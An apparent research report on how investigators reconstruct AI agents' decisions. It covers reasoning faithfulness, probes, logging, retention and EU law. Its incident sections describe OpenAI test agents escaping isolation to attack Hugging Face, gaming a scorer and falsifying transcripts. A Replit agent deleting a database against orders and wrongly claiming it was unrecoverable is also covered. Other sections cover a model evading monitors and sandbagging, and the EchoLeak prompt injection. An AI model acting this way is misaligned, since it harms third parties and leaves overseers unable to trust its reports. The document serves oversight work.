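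Ezell and colleagues also distinguish errors in what an agent observes, understands, decides and carries out. The agent's stated reasoning can help an investigator tell these apart. If the reasoning at step 3 was "A is €220 cheaper, but company policy names B", the auditor could largely rule out that the model had misread the prices. The auditor could also test whether the policy page influenced the choice by removing it and rerunning the step. Without the stated reasoning, the auditor would have to work through every text in the model input.

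According to Ezell and colleagues, public databases of AI incidents usually lack this material because reporting is voluntary and the text can be sensitive. They want developers and deployers to keep it for investigators, but warn that its value depends on how the developer trained the model. Penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to keep cheating without revealing this in its reasoning.

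### How researchers test whether reasoning is faithful

Reasoning is faithful in the sense relevant here if it mentions the things that influenced the answer. Researchers often test this with hints:

1. They ask the model a question, usually with several possible answers, and record its choice.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that the user favours option C.
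3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness score is then

F = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

Some of the switches happen by chance. Suppose the purchasing company runs such a test with the preference as the hint. As in the earlier reruns, the agent orders from B in 10 of 100 runs with neither text and in 80 with the preference alone. The reasoning mentions the preference in 56 of those 80, which gives an apparent F of 70 per cent, but about 10 of the 80 orders would have gone to B anyway. If the reasoning mentions the preference in all 10, the true score for the other 70 is 46/70, or 66 per cent. If it mentions the preference in none of them, the true score is 56/70, or 80 per cent.

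Researchers found early on that a biased prompt could change a model's answer without the model's explanation mentioning the bias. In 2025 Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* extended this finding to models that produce a separate reasoning text, which also often omitted the hint that had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated such tests on newer open-weight reasoning models. Overall faithfulness, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, was 69.7 per cent when judged by a Claude Sonnet model and 82.6 per cent when judged by a combination of text matching and a locally run model. Both methods ranked the tested models in the same order, so the tests are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a particular model omits a hint.

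The two methods' scores differed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that appeal to the user's opinion. The stored preference for supplier B resembles such a hint because it also tells the model what the user wants. Part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as an acknowledgement. If the agent writes "The company likes B, and B also delivers sooner, so I'll order from B", one judge could accept that it named the preference as the cause, and another could decide that it gave the earlier delivery as its reason.

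*Lie to Me* also found that the reasoning and the final answer acknowledged hints at different rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same kind of difference in open-weight models. A company that saves only the agent's messages to the user may therefore lose an acknowledgement that appeared only in the reasoning.

### What the auditor can infer from a mention or an omission

Hint tests measure how often the reasoning leaves out something that mattered. The auditor also needs to know how often the reasoning mentions something that did not matter, which the score F does not measure. A model that lists every document in its input would get a perfect score.

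Suppose the auditor initially gives a 50 per cent chance that the preference influenced the order. The reasoning mentions it 70 per cent of the time if it did, and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. Bayes' rule gives:

P(influence | mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

P(influence | not mentioned) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.27

A mention is useful evidence, and an omission makes influence less likely without ruling it out. But if the model mentions irrelevant preferences 60 per cent of the time, the probability of influence becomes 54 per cent after a mention and 43 per cent after an omission, so the reasoning is almost worthless for this question. The 70 per cent figure is close to the lower result in *Lie to Me*, but the 20 and 60 per cent figures are invented. A company could estimate both rates for its own agent by adding some preferences that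 change the order and some that do not. With a hosted model, it could measure only how often the summary mentions them.

How much an agent's stated reasoning reveals also depends on how much reasoning the task requires. An agent that has to compare 30 contracts will probably need to write down some of the comparison to get it right, so the text will contain real steps of the decision. Following a stored preference for one supplier takes almost no reasoning, so the model could easily do it without mentioning it. If the stated reasoning for the chair order leaves out such a preference, the auditor can therefore conclude little from the omission.

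OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The more detailed system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack, a technology news site. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

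These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The findings also concern the September model, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. They give the auditor little reason to suspect deliberate concealment in an ordinary purchase. But an investigator who suspects that an agent broke a rule should not treat reasoning that mentions no violation as evidence that the agent complied.

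### Information that the model does not write down

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, as it processes its input. These can contain information that never appears in the model's reasoning or answer, as Zheng and colleagues found with their classifier for faulty steps.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, looked for signs of two memory needs just before an agent's next action. One was the need to compress older history, and the other was the need to recall evidence that was no longer in the context. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs, and a language model labelled the points where either need arose. At each point they took the model's final hidden state for the last token of the input, a list h_t of 4,096 numbers, and trained a simple probe on it:

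p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and uses the function σ to turn the sum into a probability. Training changed only the weights and the constant, not the language model. Each question's points were either all in the training data or all in the test data, so the probe could not score well by recognising questions from training.

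The researchers measured the probe's performance with AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random point where the need is present than to a random point where it is absent. Random guessing gets 0.5. The probe reached 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. A predictor that used only observable facts, such as the length of the context and the number of turns, reached 0.758 for compression and 0.549 for recall. So the length of the history explains much of the need to compress, but almost none of the need to recall.

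In the chair example, a recall probe might indicate that the model lacked an earlier piece of evidence at step 3, perhaps because compaction had removed the finance department's instruction to take the cheapest offer. The auditor would then know to compare the summary with the original history, but the probe would not show which evidence was missing or why the agent chose B. Wang and colleagues claim only that the hidden states predict these needs, not that they cause the agent's behaviour, and the labels are another model's judgement. Even on recall alone, a probe with an AUROC of 0.765 makes many errors.

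Ordinary logs do not contain a model's hidden states, but a company running an open-weight model may be able to recompute them later instead of saving them. The model computes these states from its input, so someone with the complete request, the archived weights and the same software can reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences. To reproduce the state just before an action, the input must also include any reasoning the model had already written. With a hosted model, only the provider could do this.

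## What have investigators recovered after real incidents?

Most tests so far have used benchmarks or staged faults, where the researchers decided what to record. After a real incident, investigators have to work with what the operator happened to keep, and the operator often decides how much of it they see.

### What investigators are advised to ask for

The framework of Ezell and colleagues borrows from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors, such as the agent's training, system prompt and harness, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information the agent received, are specific to one use. Cognitive errors are the failures of observation, understanding, decision and execution described earlier. In the chair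 order, an instruction in the system prompt to favour established suppliers would be a system factor, the stored preference would be a contextual factor, and misreading €3,960 as the higher price would be a cognitive error.

To find out which factors apply, investigators need three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness
- system documentation and access, including versions, change logs, settings and, after a serious incident, access to the model itself
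- tool information, including what each tool returned, its errors, and its state before and after the agent used it

Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with the complete versions available to investigators on request.

The framework has no separate item for an agent's memory. The closest item is the data a tool stores about a user for personalisation. Like a request capture, a complete activity log would contain only the memories that reached the model.

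*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 23 experts to list what to record when someone attacks an agent. For memory, the list includes every read and write, plus the version number. It also includes a full copy if the memory has no versions or the agent can write to it. Since most agents with memory can write to it, the list usually calls for both a snapshot of the memory and a journal of reads and writes.

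| Evidence | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | Complete, available on request | As complete as possible, in tamper-proof storage |
| Model's reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Contents of the agent's memory | Only what entered the model input | Yes, by version or in full |
| Changes to memory | No separate item | Yes |
| Retrieved documents | The text the model received | The text or its version, and its origin |
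| Tools | Calls, results, errors, state before and after | Calls, arguments and responses |
| Who passed the task to whom | No separate item | The whole chain |

Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how a company could store all this efficiently. They also warn that an attacker who knows what the reports contain could design an attack that doesn't show up in them.

### Who held the records of the Hugging Face attack

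In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents was serving customers. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They operated "under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

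Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face's forensic team reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the company's server logs. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their full reasoning, and the server where the agents had exchanged messages.

OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company had some of this evidence before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using an internal server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, then restarted the evaluations on a new server two days later. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July.

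According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. It connected the activity to the attack the next day, after asking Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learning that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

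The investigators had far better access than the auditor of the chair order could expect, but OpenAI controlled much of it. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. It also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

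The two reports don't match in every detail. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says 14 credentials were found that day. They may be counting the same discovery differently.

### Checking the transcripts against the messages

On their first visit, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for studying the attack, but they couldn't show how many other agents used the message board without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's location and found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

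The message board was just as hard to read because the agents had split files into small pieces. The copy contained 1.2 million entries. The investigators reassembled these into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and used a pattern search to sort most entries by type. They decoded 4,489 files but ran or inspected far fewer. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

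The investigators had both the messages on the board and the agents' transcripts, so they could check one against the other. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had gaps. Some ended early, and others had lost their most recent part when the agent's isolated workspace was reset to an earlier state.

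A sample of 100 is fairly small. If 90 of the messages had a matching action, the Wilson interval would run from 83 to 94 per cent. The method is still good, and the auditor of the chair order could copy it by drawing some of supplier B's invoices at random and checking the tool log for each order. However, this check cannot detect activity that neither system recorded, and the agents also exchanged some messages elsewhere, for example through an outside file service.

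The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The estimates are good enough to show that the attack grew during 11 July, but may not be precise enough to establish which of two agents made a discovery first.

The copy of the message board was taken on 20 July, a week after the period under investigation. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that ran the server, so they could have changed or deleted old messages. The investigators saw agents try this but never succeed, and consider it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. A journal stored where the agents couldn't reach it would have shown whether any messages had been changed or deleted.

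The investigators could say much less about the period before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to the new server. They saw one transcript from that period and none of the messages posted between 26 June and 6 July. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so those messages may still exist.

### Transcripts that the agents altered

The agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had interfered with the system that carries out tool calls, so the transcript recorded a command that never ran.

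An investigator can therefore trust the harness's record of a call only if the agent can't change what the harness receives. If the agent might have changed it, the investigator needs a record the agent couldn't alter, such as supplier B's invoice.

In the cases METR examined, the agents reasoned about deceiving the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators argue that if agents had hidden all traces of what they did, there should also be some partly successful attempts, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how good the search was, and the search missed at least one falsified transcript.

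The investigators could not read all this material themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data for a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators corrected these errors and expect that they missed others. They also can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of this.

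### How firmly the investigators stated a motive

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. A month later, METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in how the scorer worked.

This conclusion rests largely on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. A model labelled the reasons that each agent gave, and an agent could have several:

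| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a specific aim | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. The July explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

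The agents' reasoning is more convincing when it explains behavior that looks absurd in the tool calls. Agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer. They could have submitted it for a perfect score, but many kept looking for other ways to cheat, and hundreds attacked another company. According to their reasoning, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. The investigators could test this expectation against the actual scorer, but they had no similar way to check a motive.

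OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators also couldn't test the motive by rerunning the model's decisions, for instance with the messages from other agents removed. Their conclusions about what caused the attack come from reading the record.

The investigation covered what Ezell and colleagues call contextual factors and cognitive errors much better than system factors. One contextual factor was the test itself. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had such tasks. The agreed scope excluded how training had contributed. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but the investigators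 could not pursue this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry, including the role of training, could take weeks or months.

The investigators also could not answer the much simpler question of why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that some outside process ended them. With a log from the software that starts and stops the agents, they could probably have found out.

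### The delay in the Medicare case

The Medicare case concerns access to a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, 44 to 74 days later, and reported it on 10 September. By comparison, OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face after about a week.

These dates show which kinds of record were at risk, though not that any evidence was lost. A log that the operator deletes after 30 days would have been gone by 18 July. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, though a company may keep records of its internal runs for longer. A complete transcript in permanent storage would have been as useful in August as in June, but a web page or memory store copied later might have changed in the meantime.

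The delay also affects evidence held by others. A portal's operator may have access logs that could confirm or contradict an agent's transcript, but it has no reason to keep them longer than usual until someone reports the incident.

### The Replit agent's account of a deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an online programming platform. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. Lemkin published parts of his conversation with the agent.

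Lemkin had the chat, and Replit had the platform's records and earlier versions of the database. The missing data confirmed the deletion. When Lemkin asked whether he could restore the database, the agent said this was impossible. He might have given up the data if he had accepted that answer, but he tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

The agent also wrote later that it had panicked. Lemkin could disprove its statement about the rollback by pressing a button, but he had no similar test for the panic. To find out why the agent ignored his instruction, an investigator would first check whether the instruction was still in the model input just before the deletion, since compaction can remove such instructions.

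### Stored text as a cause

The message board in the Hugging Face case worked much like a shared memory store. One agent left text there, and others later read it and acted on it.

In the clearest example, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible sent a file of notes to another agent, which had arrived on the board with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent's reasoning shows that it decided not to inspect a piece of source code because, according to the notes, its predecessor had already done so. Xu and colleagues' MemUse is meant to detect this kind of specific use. The second agent then assigned work to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

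METR could follow these links because the messages survived word for word and the transcripts showed who had written and read them, whereas there was no such record for the preference for supplier B.

The investigators attribute the agents' false expectation about the scorer to the research paper on ExploitGym, which the agents had read. Nobody reran the agents without the paper, so we don't know how many would have behaved differently.

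In other cases, investigators know which text was involved but not how it took effect. In 2025, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data, a weakness they called EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak and could identify the email as a contextual factor, but they couldn't tell from public information whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as coming from outside or had recognised this and followed them anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences.

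Pustozerova and colleagues list a comparable weakness from 2026, called ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A published weakness shows that a text could steer an agent, but not that this happened to any customer. Pustozerova and colleagues also write that there are many academic papers on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in actual use.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users too much. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI had made several changes, including one to how the model used memory. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thought the changes might have caused the problem in combination. The suspected memory change was a system factor that affected how the model used memories in general, so looking through any one user's stored entries would not have revealed it.

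## How much do cost, privacy and law allow to be kept?

If the purchasing company had kept every model input and every version of the agent's memory, the auditor could have read what the model received at step 3. Storing these records for a single agent would have cost very little. Deletion periods and data protection law are bigger obstacles than cost.

### Storing the agent's memory

Suppose the memory store takes up 2 MB and one entry changes with each decision. If the company copies the whole store at each of 10,000 decisions, the copies take up 20 GB. If it instead records only the changes in a journal, at 2 KB each, the journal takes up 20 MB, a thousandth as much.

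Rebuilding a past state from a long journal is slow, so the company might also save a full copy after every k changes. For N changes of c bytes each and a store of S bytes, the total is

N · c + (N / k) · S

With a copy after every 1,000 changes, the total is 20 MB + 10 × 2 MB = 40 MB, and nobody has to replay more than 1,000 changes.

Software can also save space by storing repeated text only once. It files each piece of text under a hash of that text. When the same text comes up again, it records only the hash, which takes 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. If the 2 MB store consists of 1,000 entries and one changes between copies, each new copy needs only 1,000 hashes and the changed entry, about 34 KB in total.

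| Method | Space for 10,000 decisions (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Full copy at each decision | 20 GB |
| Copy at each decision, repeated entries stored once | about 340 MB |
| Journal with a full copy after every 1,000 changes | 40 MB |
| Journal only | 20 MB |

The same method works well for request captures, because harnesses like Codex repeat the whole conversation in every request. If a run has 100 model calls and each adds 4 KB, the full requests take up 4 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 20 MB. Storing each addition once takes about 0.6 MB, including the lists of hashes. But the repeated text has to be identical. If the system prompt contains the current time, its hash changes with every request, so the software has to split the prompt and hash the parts separately.

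At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing the full copies of one agent's memory would cost only 40 cents a month. A company running 100,000 such agents would pay €40,000 a month for full copies and €40 for journals.

Screenshots take much more storage than text. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them for a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for text records that point to the content. Storing repeated images only once saves little, because a change to the clock in the corner of the screen gives the whole file a new hash. A harness can often fetch the output of a command again, but it can't recover a screen that has since changed. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping only cropped regions or the differences between successive images, though cropping could remove the pop-up that misled the agent.

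### Delays and false alarms

Shah and Kathrotia measured the size and write time of their state-transfer records in 20,000 calls. The records averaged 524 bytes, from 421 for an observation to 711 for an action, excluding the full text they point to. Writing a record typically took 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, or 81.6 for a compaction, where the software also compares the identifiers before and after.

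Checking an action before it happens adds delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which also signs its records, adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, and more than 23.1 milliseconds for 1 per cent of calls. Signing accounts for only part of this delay, which also includes sending the call to the checking service and applying the rules. An agent that makes 300 tool calls would wait about 2.5 seconds in total, while a single model response can take 1 to 30 seconds.

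Aegis also wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, a run with 300 harmless calls would produce three or four false alarms. If a person has to review them, the reviews will cost the company far more than the delay.

Some checks need a language model, for example to tell whether a summary still contains a user's instruction in different words. Each of these checks adds a model call, and Shah and Kathrotia have not measured what the calls cost or how many real failures the checks would catch.

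### Records that expire before the inquiry

Suppose the employee praised supplier B on 15 March, the agent ordered the chairs on 1 October, and the auditor asks about the order on 1 February. If the company deletes request captures after 30 days, the model input for step 3 disappears on 31 October. If it keeps them for six months, the auditor can still read that input in February. But the capture showing how the preference entered the memory store disappears on 15 September, two weeks before the agent acts on that preference.

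To trace a memory to its source, the company has to keep the original record for at least

R = (age of the memory at the decision) + (delay until the inquiry)

Here R is 200 + 123 = 323 days. A fixed retention period that starts when the software writes a log entry therefore suits memory badly, because an agent may use an old memory entry for years. Shah and Kathrotia's rule of keeping the source for as long as the memory exists solves this, unless the software deletes or overwrites the memory before the inquiry begins.

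The model provider may have a copy of the requests, but the company can't count on it. Ezell and colleagues reported a 30-day retention period for Anthropic, but providers revise these periods and customers can negotiate others, so the period that applies depends on the contract in force on the day of the order. Under zero-retention terms, the provider normally keeps no text after it returns the response, so the company's own capture may be the only one. That capture can be more complete under such terms, because the provider can't look up an earlier response by its identifier and the harness has to send the whole history each time.

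Companies also have fewer records than they think. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations of employees who used AI tools without their employer's approval. Clients often took three days to look for a log, then reported that they couldn't find it or had never stored it. Firewall records of connections to AI services were likely to disappear first. Wityak gives no figures on how often this happens, but a company can test its own records by trying to reconstruct one ordinary decision from six months ago.

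### Deleting a memory that is also evidence

Suppose the entry had been "Marie in Lyon prefers supplier B", and Marie now asks the company to delete it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. It also requires companies to limit what they collect and how long they keep it.

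Deleting the entry from the current memory store is easy, but the sentence is also in the March conversation, the journal, perhaps hundreds of snapshots, and every request that contained the preference. If the company stored repeated text under its hash, deleting the sentence once removes it from every snapshot that refers to it. The company can also use the lineage records that help an auditor trace a memory to its source to find later entries derived from that memory.

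Another option is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key. Destroying Marie's key makes her sentence unreadable everywhere, including in backups, without changing the journal. But if the agent merged her preference into "The company prefers supplier B" and stored that entry without encrypting it with her key, the entry stays readable. It doesn't name her, but the record of where it came from is lost.

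Either method also removes the auditor's evidence. The GDPR allows a company to keep data it needs for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation, so if supplier A had already sued over the order, the company could probably refuse to delete the entry for the time being. Keeping every employee's remarks indefinitely in case someone asks about a purchase is much harder to justify. Shah and Kathrotia's rule has the same weakness, because an agent's memory and the source conversation kept with it could last as long as the company uses the agent.

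Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and list redaction, selective recording and restricted access as possible ways to reduce it, but they have not established which of these would leave enough detail for an audit.

### Keeping only a hash

Some designs try to avoid the conflict by deleting the text and keeping its hash. In Sharif's draft log format, the operator responds to an erasure request by replacing the log entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the time and the original type of action. The tombstone should also keep a hash of the deleted content if the entry had one.

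The auditor can use this hash to check whether a surviving copy of the sentence, for example in an email from Marie's manager, matches the original, but can't restore a deleted sentence from the hash.

A hash may also fail to protect Marie, because short, predictable texts are easy to guess. If the company has 500 employees, 20 offices and 100 suppliers, there are a million sentences of the form "Marie in Lyon prefers supplier B". An ordinary laptop can hash all of them in seconds and find the one that matches. The EU's data protection authorities warned about this in their *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) and classed hashing as pseudonymisation, which makes it harder to link data to a person but does not make the data anonymous.

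Whether a hash counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data in every case and for every person. Hashes may therefore be personal data for the company, which has the list of employees, but not for an outside auditor who receives only the hashes and has no realistic way to identify anyone. Sharif's draft tells operators to look for personal data in log entries "even in hashed form", which fits poorly with its advice to keep the content hash after an erasure request.

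Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. A keyed hash depends on a secret key as well as the text, so an outsider can't test guesses about the text. The company still can, as long as it has the key. If it destroys the key, nobody can test guesses, but the auditor can't use the hash to confirm Marie's sentence either.

### Log duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on logs cover only high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so they would not apply to the chair order. But suppose the company uses the same software to screen applicants for a job in Lyon, and the agent has stored the preference "The Lyon office wants people with experience in the furniture trade".

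*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

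Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Article 26(6), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* reproduces, sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If the purchasing company built its own screening agent, it would be both provider and deployer. The company that supplies the language model isn't necessarily the provider of the agent, so these articles might not require it to keep its copies of the requests.

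None of the three articles expressly requires a copy of the agent's memory, and only the biometric rule requires the log to contain input data. *Record Keeping*, from aai-institute, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

The logs should arguably still cover memory. If the stored preference leads the agent to reject suitable applicants, the change that created the preference is relevant to identifying a risk, which is one of Article 12's purposes. A log that omits all changes to memory might fail the requirement. But Article 12 requires a record of events, and an entry such as "memory 31 changed at 14:05" records an event without its content. The lawmakers also named input data where they clearly wanted it logged. The most plausible reading is that the provider of an agent with memory should at least log when the agent's memory changes, but need not keep snapshots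 or complete model inputs. A regulator or court could read the article more broadly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. For systems already in use by the relevant date, the duties apply only if the design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent's memory alone could change its behaviour considerably, and it is unclear whether this would count as a change in design.

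The AI Act and the GDPR also defer to other law, which leaves some doubt about erasure. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR has an exception for data that a company must keep under another law. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a legal baseline for planning retention. This seems sensible for a log of events, but it is a weak basis for keeping every memory about an applicant, because the Act doesn't clearly require the company to record those memories.

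Six months can also be short compared with the time an authority has to act. For the systems it supervises, the European Commission's AI Office can impose fines up to five years after an infringement ends. The amended Act lets the AI Office order a company to keep all the data the office considers necessary for an investigation. Such an order can stop further deletions, but the office may learn of the problem only after the company has lawfully deleted its logs.

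### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a rejected applicant a more direct way to get an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require the deployer to explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right depends on the Act's high-risk classification, which for recruitment also takes effect on 2 December 2027.

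The applicant is entitled to an explanation but not to the model input or the memory store. The company might explain that the agent ranked the applications, that a manager chose from the top ten, and that relevant experience counted most. If the preference for furniture experience had moved the applicant from eighth place to fifteenth, this explanation would omit why the applicant missed the top ten. Without the old memory, the company might not know this, and neither the applicant nor a regulator could easily find out. Article 86 therefore gives careful companies a reason to keep evidence, but it doesn't specify what evidence to keep.

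### What an internet draft gets wrong about the Act

Companies may try to comply by adopting a ready-made log format, so these formats need to describe the law correctly. Sharif's draft of August 2026 claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards or common specifications, but the article contains no such requirement. The draft's wording resembles a sentence from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act that was dropped from the final version.

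The draft also puts the six-month minimum in Article 12(1), although it is in Articles 19 and 26. It gives August 2026 as the start date, although the EU had published the postponement in July. It presents the duty to record the period of each use as a general rule, but that duty applies only to remote biometric identification. The format may still be useful, but a company can't rely on the draft as evidence of what the law requires.

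Elsewhere in the Act, if a provider follows a European standard that the EU has recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. But these standards have been delayed, which is one reason the 2026 amendment gives for postponing the high-risk duties. Sharif's draft cites a European standard on transparency, prEN 18229-1, whose prefix "prEN" marks it as a draft. The Commission is also due to issue guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 26. Until the standards and guidelines are ready, each provider has to decide for itself which events are relevant.

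### What a signature proves

An auditor also needs to know whether someone has changed the log since the agent acted. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

| Level | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can edit the log | An edit may leave no trace |
| 1, append-only | The system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | The entries have no cryptographic link that would reveal a change |
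| 2, hash-chained | Each entry contains the hash of the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all later hashes |
| 3, signed | A digital signature lets an outsider check the entries | The holder of the key can sign a false or incomplete log |

At level 3, a valid signature on the chair order shows that the holder of the key signed this entry and that nobody has changed it since. If the purchasing company holds the key, it could still rewrite the log and sign the new version. Sharif's draft reduces this risk by allowing an outside service to confirm when an entry existed. With that confirmation, the company could not present an entry written in February as one from October.

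A signature protects a log only from the time of signing. Nian and colleagues point out that someone could have changed the log before then without leaving a trace. If the company kept an editable log from October to January and signed it only when the auditor called, the auditor couldn't tell from the signature whether anyone had changed the log during those months.

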